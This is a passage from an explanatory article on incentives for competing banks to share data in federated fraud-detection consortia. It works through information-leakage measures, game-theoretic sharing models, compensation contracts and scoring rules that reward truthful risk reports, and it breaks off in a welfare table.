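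A bank can also report less precisely. If there are eight equally likely fraud rates and it reports only whether its own is in the lower or upper half, leakage falls from three bits to one. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing*, developed this kind of rounding to protect business secrets such as averages and proportions. In the cases they analysed, it usually distorted the data by at most about three times the theoretical minimum for the same protection when the rounding steps were small.

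### Why use mutual information anyway

Mutual information has faults, but a limit on it covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, which a list of known attacks cannot do. This is because nothing a rival does to an update can increase what the update reveals about the bank's records.

Mutual information also suits the way competitors use information. *A Tunable Measure for Information Leakage* (2018) explains that it corresponds to an adversary who gradually refines their beliefs, rather than one who must guess a password exactly. A better estimate of Bank C's fraud rate is useful to Bank A's sales staff even if it isn't exact.

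Members can also estimate mutual information in advance. *A Quantitative Metric for Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning* (2021) proposes doing so before each upload to decide whether the update is safe to send. Mutual information is hard to estimate for large models, so researchers often calculate an upper limit instead. *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning* (2025) warns that a limit above the total uncertainty about the secret is meaningless. At 0.16 bits per round, for example, the limit after 100 rounds would be 16 bits. But a yes-or-no answer, such as whether Bank C's fraud rate has doubled, contains at most one bit, so the limit would not rule out the rival learning it with certainty.

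Mutual information is therefore most useful for comparing designs that expose the same secret to the same readers. A consortium could use it to choose between two noise levels without knowing κ.

### Measuring the damage more directly

The error in a rival's best guess is easier to explain to a bank's managers than the number of bits leaked. They can discuss what it would cost if competitors knew the bank's fraud rate to within 0.05 points. The reduction in error also has a maximum, because a rival can't do better than knowing the exact rate, whereas the number of bits grows without limit as the noise shrinks.

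This measure can fail badly when the secret has many parts. In an example adapted from Issa and colleagues, Bank C lists each customer as suspicious or not, tosses a coin once to decide whether to reverse every entry, and publishes the result. If half the customers are suspicious, a rival's guess about any one of them is still no better than chance, but the rival can get the whole list right in at most two guesses.

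Lin and colleagues instead measure the chance that an attacker guesses the secret to within a chosen margin. In the fraud-rate example, a rival's best guess is within 0.05 points of the truth 26% of the time before the report and 71% afterwards. The bank has to decide in advance which secret to protect and how close a guess must be to do harm. If it can't, it can use Issa and colleagues' maximal leakage, which measures the largest factor by which a report could raise the chance of guessing any possible secret. If the maximal leakage is two bits, no secret becomes more than four times easier to guess. Maximal leakage is never smaller than the mutual information, and it would have shown the difference between the two systems in Smith's example.

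None of these measures is in euros. In *Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Information Sharing in Oligopoly Competition*, Liu and Rahimian (2026) avoid this problem by calculating profits directly, without a κ. In their model, competing suppliers each have private information about demand and decide how much to produce. A platform adds noise to their reports and gives the combined forecast only to the suppliers that took part. The cost of leakage is the profit a supplier loses because its better-informed rivals change their output.

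With two identical suppliers and no other source of information, no amount of noise made sharing worthwhile. More noise hid more from the rival but made the forecast less useful. Sharing became possible if the platform added good enough information, or in some cases if there were more suppliers. In the €200,000-per-bit example, Bank C always had a profitable noise level because the assumed price was low enough. The two-supplier result doesn't apply directly to banks, because both suppliers face the same demand, while a fraud rate is specific to one bank.

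Liu and Rahimian also require that joining be profitable no matter how many others have already joined. The five banks would fail this test even after the €15,000 cut in Bank A's leakage cost, because four of them would lose money in a consortium of two.

A bank could apply the same approach to its own customers. If knowing Bank C's fraud rate would help rivals win 20 of its business clients, each bringing in €5,000 of profit a year, the leak costs Bank C €100,000 a year, regardless of how many bits of information leaked.

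## When a better model for rivals costs more than it brings in

Suppose a consortium stopped all leakage, so that no member could learn anything about another. Bank A might still lose money by joining, because Bank C would also get a better fraud model. With fewer fraud losses to cover, Bank C could cut its fees and win some of Bank A's customers. Adding noise to the updates would reduce this competitive cost, but only by making the shared model worse for everyone.

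### When the larger firm refuses

Tsoy and Konstantinov work out when two competitors would both agree to pool all their data. In their model, a firm that trains on n records has a unit cost of

$$c(n) = a + \frac{b}{n^{\beta}}$$

For a bank, *a* could be the cost of running an account with perfect fraud detection, and the second term could be the extra cost of fraud losses and false alarms. The exponent β lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller for harder tasks. Halving the extra cost takes twice as much data when β = 1 and four times as much when β = 0.5.

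The two firms then compete on quantity. Each decides how much to sell, and the price that firm 1 gets is

$$p_1 = 1 - q_1 - s\,q_2$$

where q₁ and q₂ are the quantities and s is the substitutability of the two products. At s = 0 the firms serve separate markets, and as s approaches 1 their products become identical.

Firm 1's profit is (p₁ − c₁)q₁, which is greatest when q₁ = (1 − c₁ − s q₂)/2. Firm 2 follows the same rule. Solving the two equations together gives

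$$q_1 = \frac{2 - s - 2c_1 + s\,c_2}{4 - s^2}$$

and firm 1's profit works out as the square of q₁. It rises when firm 1's own cost falls, and it drops when firm 2's cost falls.

If the firms share, both have n₁ + n₂ records and the same cost. Comparing q₁ before and after shows that firm 1 gains only if

$$\frac{2}{n_1^{\beta}} - \frac{s}{n_2^{\beta}} > \frac{2-s}{(n_1+n_2)^{\beta}}$$

The constants a and b have dropped out, so the amount of money fraud costs the firms affects how much they gain or lose by sharing, but not whether firm 1 gains.

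Suppose β = 0.5, firm 1 has 900 records and firm 2 has 100. The left side is 0.0667 − 0.1s and the right side is 0.0632 − 0.0316s, so firm 1 shares only if s is below about 0.05, meaning the firms barely compete. Firm 2 would gain from sharing at any s. If the split is 600 to 400, firm 1 gains from sharing however similar the products are.

The table gives the highest s at which the larger firm would share.

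| Records | Easy task (β = 1) | Medium task (β = 0.5) | Hard task (β = 0.25) | Medium task, competing on price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 and 100 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 800 and 200 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 700 and 300 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| 600 and 400 | 0.89 | Any | Any | 0.73 |

Sharing is more attractive when the task is harder, because extra records still help a firm that already has many. It is less attractive when firms compete on price rather than quantity, because price competition is fiercer. The difference in size between the firms matters more than either of these factors.

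The larger firm may refuse to share even when sharing would raise the firms' combined profit. In the earlier 900–100 split, with s = 0.5, a = 0.4, b = 1 and one unit of profit equal to €1 billion, sharing lowers firm 1's profit from €55.5 million to €51.7 million and raises firm 2's from €36.5 million to €51.7 million. Together they gain €11.4 million. Customers would gain too, since the firms sell more at lower prices. Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that, under quantity competition, sharing increases the total benefit to firms and customers if the firms' unit costs differ by at most s/6. In this example they differ by 0.067, which is within the limit of 0.083.

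The firms could also bargain over how much each shares. Tsoy and Konstantinov assume that they reach the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of the two firms' gains. The smaller firm then shares all its data, while the larger firm may share only part of its own. In the 900–100 case with s = 0.5, firm 1 would give about 8 of its 900 records in return for all 100 of firm 2's, provided the model has only a modest effect on costs. If the split were 600–400, firm 1 would give all 600.

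These results depend on how customers respond. In the main model, lower costs lead to lower prices and customers buy more, so both firms can grow. Tsoy and Konstantinov also tried a version in which customers spend a fixed share of their income on two identical products. In that version, the firm with more data always lost by sharing. Banking may be closer to this version, because few people open a second current account when fraud detection improves.

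Tsoy and Konstantinov simulated a negotiation to see which firms would team up in groups of three or four. The firm with the most data proposes coalitions first. On average over 10,000 random sets of firms, the coalitions got smaller as the products became more alike and the task became easier.

Huang, Dachille and Liu (2024), in *Technical Report*, studied an established firm that faces a newcomer. Each firm can charge more if its own model improves but has to charge less if its rival's does. They prove that the firms may therefore refuse to train together even when this would improve both models. In their experiments, the firms cooperated on two sets of everyday images, where joint training often raised accuracy by ten points or more, but not on photographs of skin lesions, where accuracy would have risen from 76–78% to 80–81%. The improvement in AUPRC from joint training on synthetic payments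 was also modest, between almost nothing and four points. Accuracy and AUPRC are not comparable, but a bank that already detects fraud well might also refuse to train with its rivals.

### Sharing news about the market

Economists studied information sharing between rivals long before machine learning. Tsoy and Konstantinov cite 1984 work by Vives on firms that cannot observe demand and by Fried on unknown costs, as well as a general model by Raith from 1996. In that literature, information helps a firm choose its price or output but doesn't improve its product or make it cheaper to produce. The incentive to share then depends on what the information is about and how the firms compete.

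Suppose firm 1 learns that demand will be one unit higher than expected, and the firms compete on quantity with s = 0.5. If firm 1 keeps this to itself, it raises its output by 0.5. If it tells firm 2, firm 2 also produces more, so firm 1 adds only 0.4. Profit is the square of output, so a firm earns more on average when it responds more strongly to news, good or bad. Firm 1 is therefore better off always keeping its news secret.

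If the firms compete on price, the result reverses. When firm 2 learns that demand is high, it raises its price too, so firm 1 can raise its own by 0.67 instead of 0.5. The same calculation for news about firm 1's own costs gives the opposite answers. The table shows how much firm 1's output (or its profit margin, under price competition) changes in response to one unit of news.

| News about | Firms compete on | Response if secret | Response if shared | Does sharing pay? |
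|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Quantity | 0.50 | 0.40 | No |
| Demand | Price | 0.50 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Firm 1's cost | Quantity | 0.50 | 0.53 | Yes |
| Firm 1's cost | Price | 0.50 | 0.47 | No |

This fits Liu and Rahimian's finding that two identical suppliers with private demand forecasts could not profit from sharing them. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's model, by contrast, switching from quantity to price competition only lowers the threshold for sharing. The difference matters because a consortium may exchange both kinds of information. A joint model improves each bank's detection, while a count of one bank's fraud cases mostly helps its rivals know what to expect.

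### Contracts that keep market shares constant

If the larger firm refuses because sharing helps its rival too much, the obvious remedy is to give the rival less. Colin-Mourre and colleagues calculate exactly how much less. In their model, a firm's profit is its market share times its precision, the chance that a customer who visits the firm accepts its offer:

$$u_i = \frac{P(N_i)^r}{\sum_j P(N_j)^r + P_{\varnothing}} \times P(N_i)$$

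N is the number of records a firm has after sharing, and P(N) is the precision it achieves with them. The exponent r measures how strongly customers react to differences in precision, and P_∅ is the appeal of firms outside the agreement.

If every firm's precision rises by the same percentage, customers have no new reason to prefer one member to another. The contract achieves this in two steps. The firm with the most data receives everyone else's records, which raises its precision by some percentage. Every other firm then receives just enough records to raise its own precision by the same percentage:

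$$N_i = P^{-1}\!\left(P(n_{\text{total}})\,\frac{P(n_i)}{P(n_1)}\right)$$

Here firm 1 is the largest, lower-case n is the number of records each firm started with, and P⁻¹ converts a precision into the number of records needed to reach it. The rule doesn't include r or the appeal of outside firms, so members don't have to agree on how customers behave.

Suppose precision is 1 − 1/√n, r is 1 and there are no outside firms. If the large firm has 900 records and the small firm has 100, receiving the small firm's records raises the large firm's precision by 0.18%, from 0.9667 to 0.9684. The small firm's precision has to rise by the same proportion, from 0.9000 to 0.9016, which takes only about 3 more records.

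| | Records before | Records after | Profit change under the contract | Profit change if both share everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm | 900 | 1,000 | +0.18% | −3.3% |
| Small firm | 100 | 103 | +0.18% | +11.6% |
| Large firm | 600 | 1,000 | +0.96% | +0.5% |
| Small firm | 400 | 598 | +0.96% | +2.4% |

The contract turns the large firm's loss into a gain, but the combined gain is smaller than under full sharing. It is only about a twentieth as large in the 900–100 case and about two-thirds as large in the 600–400 case. A gain of 0.18% would probably not cover a bank's legal fees.

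Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that if no firm receives all the data under such a contract, some other contract would make every firm better off. A contract is therefore Pareto-optimal, meaning that no change can help one firm without hurting another, exactly when at least one firm gets everything. They also prove that their own contract, which meets this condition, gives a firm no reason to understate how many records it has, provided that each extra record improves precision by less than the one before. A firm that hides data gains by holding its rivals back, but it loses at least as much by getting less data from them. Because firms can't exchange fractions of a record, there may still be a tiny incentive to cheat, which is at most 0.06% of profit in one example where the smallest firm has 100 records.

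To test the contract, the researchers used bookings from the travel site Expedia. They trained random forests to predict which of 100 groups of hotels a customer would book from, and divided 20,000 records among two to ten imaginary firms. Every firm's profit rose. The smallest gain was 8%, with two very unequal firms and an easy version of the task, and the largest was 68%, with many similar firms and a hard version. The measured precision didn't follow the smooth curve that the proof requires, but firms still gained little by hiding data. One firm acting alone could gain at most 0.04%, and when two firms hid data, neither gained more than 1.4%.

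The hotel gains are much larger than 0.18% because a model that predicts one of 100 hotel groups has a lot of room to improve. They may also overstate the contract's benefits, because customers on a booking site respond directly to the recommendations, whereas few people choose a bank for its fraud model.

### Letting the weaker firm catch up slowly

Another approach controls how good each firm's model becomes. Werner, Karimireddy and Jordan (2024), in *Defection-Free Collaboration between Competitors in a Learning System*, consider two firms that sell a model's predictions. All customers prefer the better model, but some will pay more for quality than others. If the better model has quality h and the worse one has quality l, the firms' revenues are

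$$R_h = \frac{4h^2(h-l)}{(4h-l)^2} \qquad\qquad R_l = \frac{h\,l\,(h-l)}{(4h-l)^2}$$

Both contain the factor h − l, so both fall to zero if the models are equally good. Customers then choose on price alone, and each firm undercuts the other until neither earns anything.

Suppose the better model starts at 0.8 and the worse one at 0.3, and that joint training could bring either of them up to 0.9. Counting one unit of revenue as €1 billion:

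| Arrangement | Better model | Worse model | Leader's revenue | Follower's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.80 | 0.30 | €152 million | €14.3 million |
| Only the follower helps | 0.90 | 0.30 | €179 million | €14.9 million |
| Both help, with a limit | 0.90 | 0.35 | €169 million | €16.4 million |
| Full sharing | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The follower gains by helping the leader improve its model, even if it gets no help in return. As the model improves, the leader raises its price, and the follower can then charge more too.

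Werner and colleagues designed a training scheme that ends at the Nash bargaining solution, which in this example is the third arrangement. In every round, the follower tests the leader's model on its own data and reports the errors so that the leader can improve. A formula then gives the highest quality the follower can reach without the leader earning less than in the previous round, and the leader helps the follower up to that limit. Since neither firm loses revenue in any round, neither has a reason to quit halfway. The leader has to improve gradually, because a sudden jump could leave the follower unable to reach its agreed quality without costing the leader money.

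The scheme worked in a test on handwritten digits, in which each firm had 1,000 images. But it relies on both firms to report their errors honestly, and each would have a reason not to. The collapse to zero is also unlikely in banking. Banks with identical fraud models would still differ in their branches, apps and loan terms, so they would not have to compete on price alone.

### Keeping direct competitors apart

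A consortium could avoid strengthening a bank's rivals by never letting the bank's data reach them. Chen and colleagues propose a way to form groups that meet this condition. The coordinator draws up two maps, one of who would benefit from whose data and one of who competes with whom. It looks for groups in which no two members compete, and within those groups it finds sets of members that all help each other, directly or through others. It then merges these sets if that helps someone and brings no competitors together.

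The arrangement must follow two rules. A member benefits only if it also benefits someone else, which excludes free-riders, and no member's data may reach a competitor, even indirectly. If Bank A helps a distant Bank D, and Bank D helps Bank A's rival, the arrangement breaks the second rule.

In tests with ten participants, the benefit over training alone varied a good deal. The average AUC for predicting deaths in intensive care, using data from American hospitals, rose from 0.58 to 0.75. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 5 points on the simpler of two image tasks. On the harder one, it usually rose but fell from 30% to 28% in one setting.

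The method has a serious drawback for money laundering. In the €60,000 case, Banks A, B and C each have a piece of the chain because their customers pay each other. Banks whose customers often pay each other are likely to operate in the same area and probably compete. Chen and colleagues' rules would separate the three banks and might group each with a bank abroad that had never handled the gang's money. In Ni and colleagues' formula for what a member contributes, all the value comes from pairs of banks that deal with each other, so a group without competitors could lose most of it. The approach seems better suited to general fraud models, since a bank can learn what stolen card use looks like from a bank on another continent.

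### Paying the member that loses

In the earlier example, firm 1 lost €3.8 million by sharing and firm 2 gained €15.2 million. Any payment from firm 2 to firm 1 between those amounts would leave both better off, with no need to withhold data. The amount is hard to set because only firm 1 knows what it expects to lose, and it has an incentive to exaggerate.

Nguyen, Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, base the payment on something easier to estimate. Each member has a modelled loss, a prediction of how wrong its own model would be given the amount of data it trains on. For each pair of competitors, the member with the higher loss pays the one with the lower loss:

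$$p_{12} = \xi\,\gamma_{12}\,(\epsilon_2 - \epsilon_1)$$

Here p is what member 1 receives from member 2, ε is each member's modelled loss, γ measures how closely the two compete, and ξ (xi) is the rate of compensation. If ξ is €1 million, γ is 0.5, and the losses are 0.2 for member 1 and 0.3 for member 2, member 2 pays member 1 €50,000. Each payment goes to another member, so the consortium needs no outside money. Nguyen and colleagues also cap ξ so that no member pays more per unit of the gap in losses than it earns from that unit, because otherwise the payers would leave.

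In a simulation, ten organisations could generate artificial training data at their own expense. Competition made them generate less, because part of the benefit went to rivals. At a moderate level of competition, the payments recovered about 28–35% of the total benefit lost to competition. With stronger competition, the figure ranged from 23% on the easiest image task to 39% on the hardest.

Compensation removed some of the problem but left most of it. The payments also depend on how much data a member has, which may be a poor measure of what a bank contributes.

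### Do the assumptions fit fraud detection?

Most of these models count records and treat them as interchangeable. Tsoy and Konstantinov assume in their main results that every firm's data comes from the same distribution, and so do Colin-Mourre and colleagues. But banks have different customers, and almost all of their records are ordinary payments. Data from a small bank that has just broken up a network of mule accounts could improve the shared model more than data from a large bank with ten times as many salary payments.

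Differences between members' data do not necessarily change who wants to share. Tsoy and Konstantinov analyzed two firms that each estimate an average, where the true averages differ. The greater the difference, the less either firm learned from the other. But the benefit to firm 1 and the help to its rival shrank in the same proportion, so the condition for sharing was still that s be below 2(n₂/n₁)². In another version, a firm was keener to share if its own model was poor or its rival's was good. This agrees with the evidence from synthetic payments that members with weak detectors tend to gain most.

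The equal-gain contract also needs a trusted central pool. Every firm sends the pool a copy of its data and gets back the amount that the contract allows. Such a pool is possible, since five banks supply their records for joint analysis in Singapore's scam-detection trial. But a bank that joined a federated scheme to keep its records on its own systems would have to give up that protection to use the pool, and the leakage cost would return. Members of a federated scheme could perhaps receive models of different quality instead, but nobody has shown that the proofs about honest reporting would still hold.

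Those proofs cover only the number of records. A bank could declare every record it has and still contribute little, for example by labelling suspected mule accounts as legitimate. The pool would count the records correctly but might not discover the false labels for months. Payments based on the amount of data have the same weakness, which is a reason to reward accurate risk reports instead.

The most important assumption is that a rival's better model can only hurt a firm. This is reasonable for hotel recommendations, but it may not hold for bank fraud, because criminals move money between banks. If Bank C closes mule accounts faster, gangs have fewer places to send what they steal from Bank A's customers, so Bank A's losses may fall too.

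It is easy to add this effect to Tsoy and Konstantinov's model. Suppose that each euro of extra cost from one firm's poor detection costs the other firm a further e euros. Firm 1's unit cost becomes a + b/n₁^β + e·b/n₂^β, and with N records in total, it gains from sharing if

$$(2-se)\left(\frac{1}{n_1^{\beta}}-\frac{1}{N^{\beta}}\right) > (s-2e)\left(\frac{1}{n_2^{\beta}}-\frac{1}{N^{\beta}}\right)$$

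If e is more than half of s, firm 1 benefits when its rival improves, and it will always share. A smaller e can also be enough. With 900 and 100 records, β = 0.5 and s = 0.5, the large firm originally refused to share, but it agrees once e is above about 0.23.

This could help explain why large banks cooperate on fraud. Large German banks are founding a joint company to fight it, even though current accounts at different banks are close substitutes. In such a market, the original model predicts that a bank with far more data than its rivals would refuse to share. The banks' similar size could also explain their cooperation, since the model predicts that well-matched rivals will often share.

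But e could also be negative. If better detection at Bank C drives the gang to open accounts at Bank A instead, Bank C's improvement adds to Bank A's costs and gives Bank A even more reason not to share its data. This danger is greatest if Bank A has the weaker detector after sharing, as the follower does under Werner and colleagues' scheme and the small firm does under the equal-gain contract. Both arrangements protect the leader by keeping another member behind, and in fraud detection the gang may move to that member and pass stolen money through its accounts, including money taken from the leader's customers.

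There seem to be no published estimates of e for banks. A consortium could start to estimate it by tracing confirmed thefts from each member's customers and recording which other members' accounts received the money. If much of the money stolen from Bank A's customers goes through accounts at Bank C, Bank A has a direct interest in improving Bank C's model.

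## Underreporting, and why a duty to share can backfire

A bank that joins a consortium still decides how much of what it knows to share. It underreports when it sends risk scores or updates that understate the risk it has found. Banks are tempted to do this because a warning helps every member, while the sender bears much of the cost.

In the €60,000 case, suppose Bank C's analysts conclude that the company wiring money abroad is probably laundering it. If Bank C reports this, the pensioner at Bank A may get the money back and Bank B may find a mule account. But Bank C pays for the investigation, loses a client if the suspicion is wrong, and shows its rivals what its system can detect.

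### Sending less and losing nothing

In the first example of joint training, Bank C's parameter rose from 1.0 to 2.0 and the shared parameter was 1.27. If Bank C had sent 1.0 instead, the shared parameter would have been 1.07. Bank C knows it left out 0.20, so it can add this back and use 1.27 itself while Banks A and B use 1.07.

*Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) studies rivals that distort the updates they share and keep an accurate model for themselves. In the simplest version, firms estimate an average in a single round, and each gains when its own estimate improves or its rivals' estimates get worse. As long as the others give the shared result any weight, a firm does better by distorting its message more, so the game has no equilibrium with a finite amount of distortion. Banks probably have weaker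 motives to distort, since a rival's better detection can also protect their own customers.

A bank that wishes its rivals no harm may still contribute too little. Alkarmi, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design*, use a payoff in which each extra record helps less than the one before. In one version of it, a member's benefit is

$$a = 1-\frac{1}{S+1}$$

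where S is the total data that all members contribute. Suppose S counts investigated payments in thousands, a perfect model is worth €1 million to each bank, and investigating a thousand payments costs €10,000. A bank on its own would investigate 9,000, because after that the next thousand would cost more than it brings in. Five identical banks that share a model would also stop at 9,000 in total, or 1,800 each, since each bank counts only its own benefit. The best total for the group is about 21,400.

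### What stricter checks cost in deposits

In conventional rule-based systems, more than 95% of alerts are often false, according to *Networked Markets, Fragmented Data*. Some of the customers behind those alerts will leave. Ni and colleagues represent this customer-friction cost with a logit model, a standard formula for how customers divide themselves among competing firms. Bank i's share of deposits is

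$$D_i=\frac{e^{\,v_i-\alpha\phi_i}}{\sum_k e^{\,v_k-\alpha\phi_k}}$$

Here φ is how intensively a bank monitors its customers, from 0 to 1, and α is how much customers dislike being monitored. The term v covers everything else that attracts them, including the interest rate.

Suppose five equal banks share €10 billion of deposits, α is 0.5 and none of them monitors anyone. If Bank C alone moves to full monitoring, its share falls from 20% to 13.2%. With a margin of 2% on deposits, it loses about €13.7 million a year. If all five banks move to full monitoring together, each keeps its 20%, though customers still put up with the delays.

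Each bank chooses its monitoring level φ to maximise its margin on deposits, minus the cost of monitoring and a regulatory penalty of p₀(1 − φ)². If full monitoring costs 0.5% of deposits and p₀ is €20 million, the five banks settle at φ = 0.75 when customers don't mind being monitored. At α = 0.5, they settle at 0.39, and the regulator would have to raise p₀ to €46 million to get them back to 0.75.

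Ni and colleagues call the level at α = 0 socially optimal, but they don't count the inconvenience to customers, which matters even if no bank loses by it. Some of the drop from 0.75 to 0.39 may therefore be desirable.

### Paying for accurate warnings

As a remedy, Ni and colleagues propose giving each member non-cash credit for early and accurate risk scores. A regulator could reduce the member's penalties, or the consortium could give it better access to model updates.

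The credit depends on a strictly proper scoring rule, which is a rule that gives the highest expected score only to someone who reports their true belief. Ni and colleagues use a form of the Brier score:

$$S(r,y)=1-(r-y)^2$$

where r is the reported risk and y is 1 if the payment turns out to be illicit and 0 if not. Suppose Bank C believes that a payment has a 70% chance of being illicit. If it scales its report down by a fifth, it reports 0.56.

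| Report | Score if illicit (70% chance) | Score if innocent (30% chance) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0.806 | 0.686 | 0.770 |
| 0.70 | 0.910 | 0.510 | 0.790 |
| 0.84 | 0.974 | 0.294 | 0.770 |

The loss from misreporting is the square of the distortion, here 0.14² or 0.0196. If the most Bank C could earn on this payment is €10,000, understating the risk costs it €196 on average. Exaggerating by the same amount costs just as much. (Ni and colleagues work through three payments with risks of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and an arithmetic slip makes the loss look only about half as large as it is.)

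To reward speed, the coordinator adds up the scores from every day before confirmation:

$$\text{credit}=\sum_{t<T}\gamma^{\,T-t}\,C\,S(r_t,y)$$

C is the loss prevented by stopping an illicit payment, and γ is a discount factor below 1. With γ at 0.87, a bank that reports a risk of 1 for ten days before an illicit payment is confirmed earns about 5.0C, while a bank that reports 0 until the last two days earns 1.6C.

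These credits have to outweigh what a bank saves by understating a risk. In Ni and colleagues' model, the combined score triggers investigations, so a bank's own report affects its workload only in proportion to its weight in that score. Suppose raising the combined score from 0 to 1 would cost Bank C €5,000 in investigation and lost business. With a weight of 20%, Bank C does best to report 0.65 instead of 0.70. With a weight of 1% it would report 0.6975, and with 41%, the share of records that the United States holds in the experiments, it would report about 0.60. Credits therefore work best in a consortium with many members of similar size, although a bank there could hardly reduce its workload by underreporting anyway.

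### Cases that nobody confirms

As Ni and colleagues write the rule, a bank receives credit when a payment is confirmed as illicit. If the coordinator scored only those payments, y would always be 1, and Bank C would maximise its credit by always reporting 1, which means calling every payment laundering.

Weather and economic forecasters face a similar problem. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) compared a forecaster who made the best possible predictions with one who added 2.5 to each of them. Over all cases, the average squared error was 0.67 for the good forecaster and 6.96 for the exaggerator. For the largest 5% of outcomes alone, the exaggerator's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12.

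The proof in Ni and colleagues' paper does score both outcomes. It also assumes that a bank's own report has no effect on whether the truth about a payment comes out. That isn't enough, because the truth about illicit payments may come out more often than the truth about innocent ones. If investigators confirm a share a of illicit payments and formally clear a share b of innocent ones, a bank that believes the risk is q does best to report

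$$r=\frac{qa}{qa+(1-q)b}$$

Suppose investigators confirm half of the illicit payments but clear only 5% of the innocent ones. A bank that sees a 4% risk would then report 29%. The coordinator could fix this by auditing a random sample of all payments. But with 0.42% of payments illicit, as in the synthetic data, auditing 10,000 of them would turn up only about 42 cases.

Another drawback of scoring only illicit payments is that a bank would earn nothing for turning launderers away, but would have more chances to earn credit if it let more of them in.

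### Does the credit cover the cost?

Ni and colleagues prove that truthful reporting is an equilibrium, exactly or nearly so depending on the number of members, if

$$\frac{V_0}{1-\gamma}\,\Pr(\text{illicit}) > c_i+\kappa_i I_i$$

V₀ is the value of detecting an illicit payment immediately, c is the bank's compliance cost, and the last term is its leakage cost. Their calibrated values are 0.247 for V₀ and 0.87 for γ, and 0.42% of payments are illicit. The left side is therefore

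$$\frac{0.247}{0.13}\times 0.0042\approx 0.008$$

For the United States, c is 0.142 and κ is 0.089, so the right side is 0.142 + 0.089 × leakage. Even with no leakage, the right side is about 18 times the left. To satisfy the condition, γ would have to exceed 0.993.

Taken literally, the calibrated model predicts that American banks would not have enough reason to report truthfully. The conflict probably arises because the two sides use different units. The left side is an amount per average payment, because it multiplies a value by the share of payments that are illicit, while the compliance cost c is an amount per investigation. When all members reported truthfully in the simulations, the system raised an alert on about 6% of payments. If each alert led to one investigation, the American compliance cost would be about 0.0086 per payment, which is close to 0.008. The other markets have compliance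 costs of at most 0.112, or 0.0068 per payment, so they would meet the condition if the leakage cost were small enough.

Leakage can't be converted in this way because the amount leaked is unknown. Ni and colleagues describe the estimate of 0.87 as consistent with their condition but don't show the calculation. The calibration therefore can't settle whether the credits would be large enough.

The left side may also make the scheme look better than it is. A bank that knew nothing could report 0.42% for every payment and still score 0.996 on average, because almost all payments are innocent. Replacing those reports with perfect predictions would add only about 0.004 to the average score. Multiplied by V₀/(1 − γ), that again comes to about 0.008, so the left side is roughly the most that any detector's information could add, and a real detector would add less.

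### Small distortions can still pay

Even if the condition holds, it rules out less than the theorem seems to. Ni and colleagues compare the total credit from truthful reporting with the total leakage cost, which shows that a bank does better by reporting truthfully than by sending nothing useful. The comparison doesn't cover the options between those two, which a bank can also choose.

Suppose Bank C's scores for a group of payments are either 0.68 or 0.72, with equal probability, and it reports 0.70 for all of them. Each report is off by 0.02, which lowers the expected score by 0.0004. With €10,000 at stake, Bank C loses €4 per payment. But it also leaks one bit less about each payment, so Bank C gains from rounding whenever withholding that bit is worth more than €4 to it.

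Larger credits would shrink such distortions but might never eliminate them. If Bank C adds random noise to its scores, it loses credit in proportion to the variance of the noise. But leakage grows without limit as the noise approaches zero, so adding a little noise saves the bank more than it costs. Suppose a bit of information is worth €10, €10,000 is at stake and the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.15. Leaving other costs aside, the best noise for the bank has a standard deviation of about 0.026. Raising the stake a hundredfold reduces that standard deviation only tenfold.

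Distortions this small would probably do little harm to detection, and a consortium might accept rounded scores from its members. The credits are better at deterring large distortions, because the penalty grows with the square of the error.

The result also depends on measuring leakage by mutual information, which can give odd results when people are dishonest. In *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, Pai and Roth (2013) give the example of a person who is embarrassed about whether she prefers rye or wheat bread. Her sandwich order has no mutual information with her taste if she orders at random, and one bit if she orders what she likes. But an observer who doesn't know her taste sees a random sandwich either way, so as long as observers believe that she orders at random, she may as well order what she likes.

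For banks, too, the harm depends on what rivals believe. If Bank C multiplies every score by 0.8, a rival that knows the rule can recover the original scores, but one that takes the scores at face value will underestimate Bank C's fraud problem. Bank C could therefore gain from scaling its scores even though the mutual information stays the same.

Members have less reason to distort their reports to limit leakage if rivals see only the combined result. *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (2011) assumes that a person's report does little harm to their privacy when it has little influence on the outcome. In a large consortium, a member who underreported would then prevent little leakage but lose just as much credit. However, the coordinator would normally still have to see each member's scores to compare them with the truth and award the credit.

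### Comparing members with each other

Confirmation can take months, and some payments are never clearly resolved. Dorner and colleagues propose a penalty that doesn't depend on confirmation. Each member pays an amount proportional to the squared difference between its update and the average update, and receives an equal share of what each of the others pays. With five members, honesty is an equilibrium if the penalty rate is above 1/15 in the units of their model. The scheme doesn't work with two members, because both are always equally far from the average and their payments cancel out.

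The researchers tested the penalty on models that recognise handwriting and classify the sentiment of tweets. When the penalty was high enough, members did best by sharing with almost no distortion, and honest members usually paid little in penalties.

However, an honest bank with unusual findings looks like one that is cheating. In the earlier example, the three banks' parameters were 1.2, 0.9 and 2.0. At a rate of €100,000 per unit of squared difference, Bank C would pay about €27,800 and Bank A would receive about €28,200, even though Bank C had discovered the mule accounts. These payments average out to zero only if each bank is equally likely to be the unusual one.

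*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) also compares members with each other, for example on whether a parameter should go up or down. Comparing directions would not catch a bank that multiplies every change by 0.8, since the direction stays the same. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026) proposes payments that sum to zero across members and make the incentive to manipulate updates fade over time. In some earlier schemes, the total gain from manipulation could grow without limit as training continued.

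### Four ways to organise sharing

Ni and colleagues used their calibrated model to simulate welfare, meaning the benefits of detection minus the costs to the banks. The table shows welfare as a percentage of its level in an ideal case where a planner makes all the banks share fully.

| Arrangement | Members | AUPRC | Missed cases | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each bank works alone | None | 0.432 | 21.9% | 53.7% |
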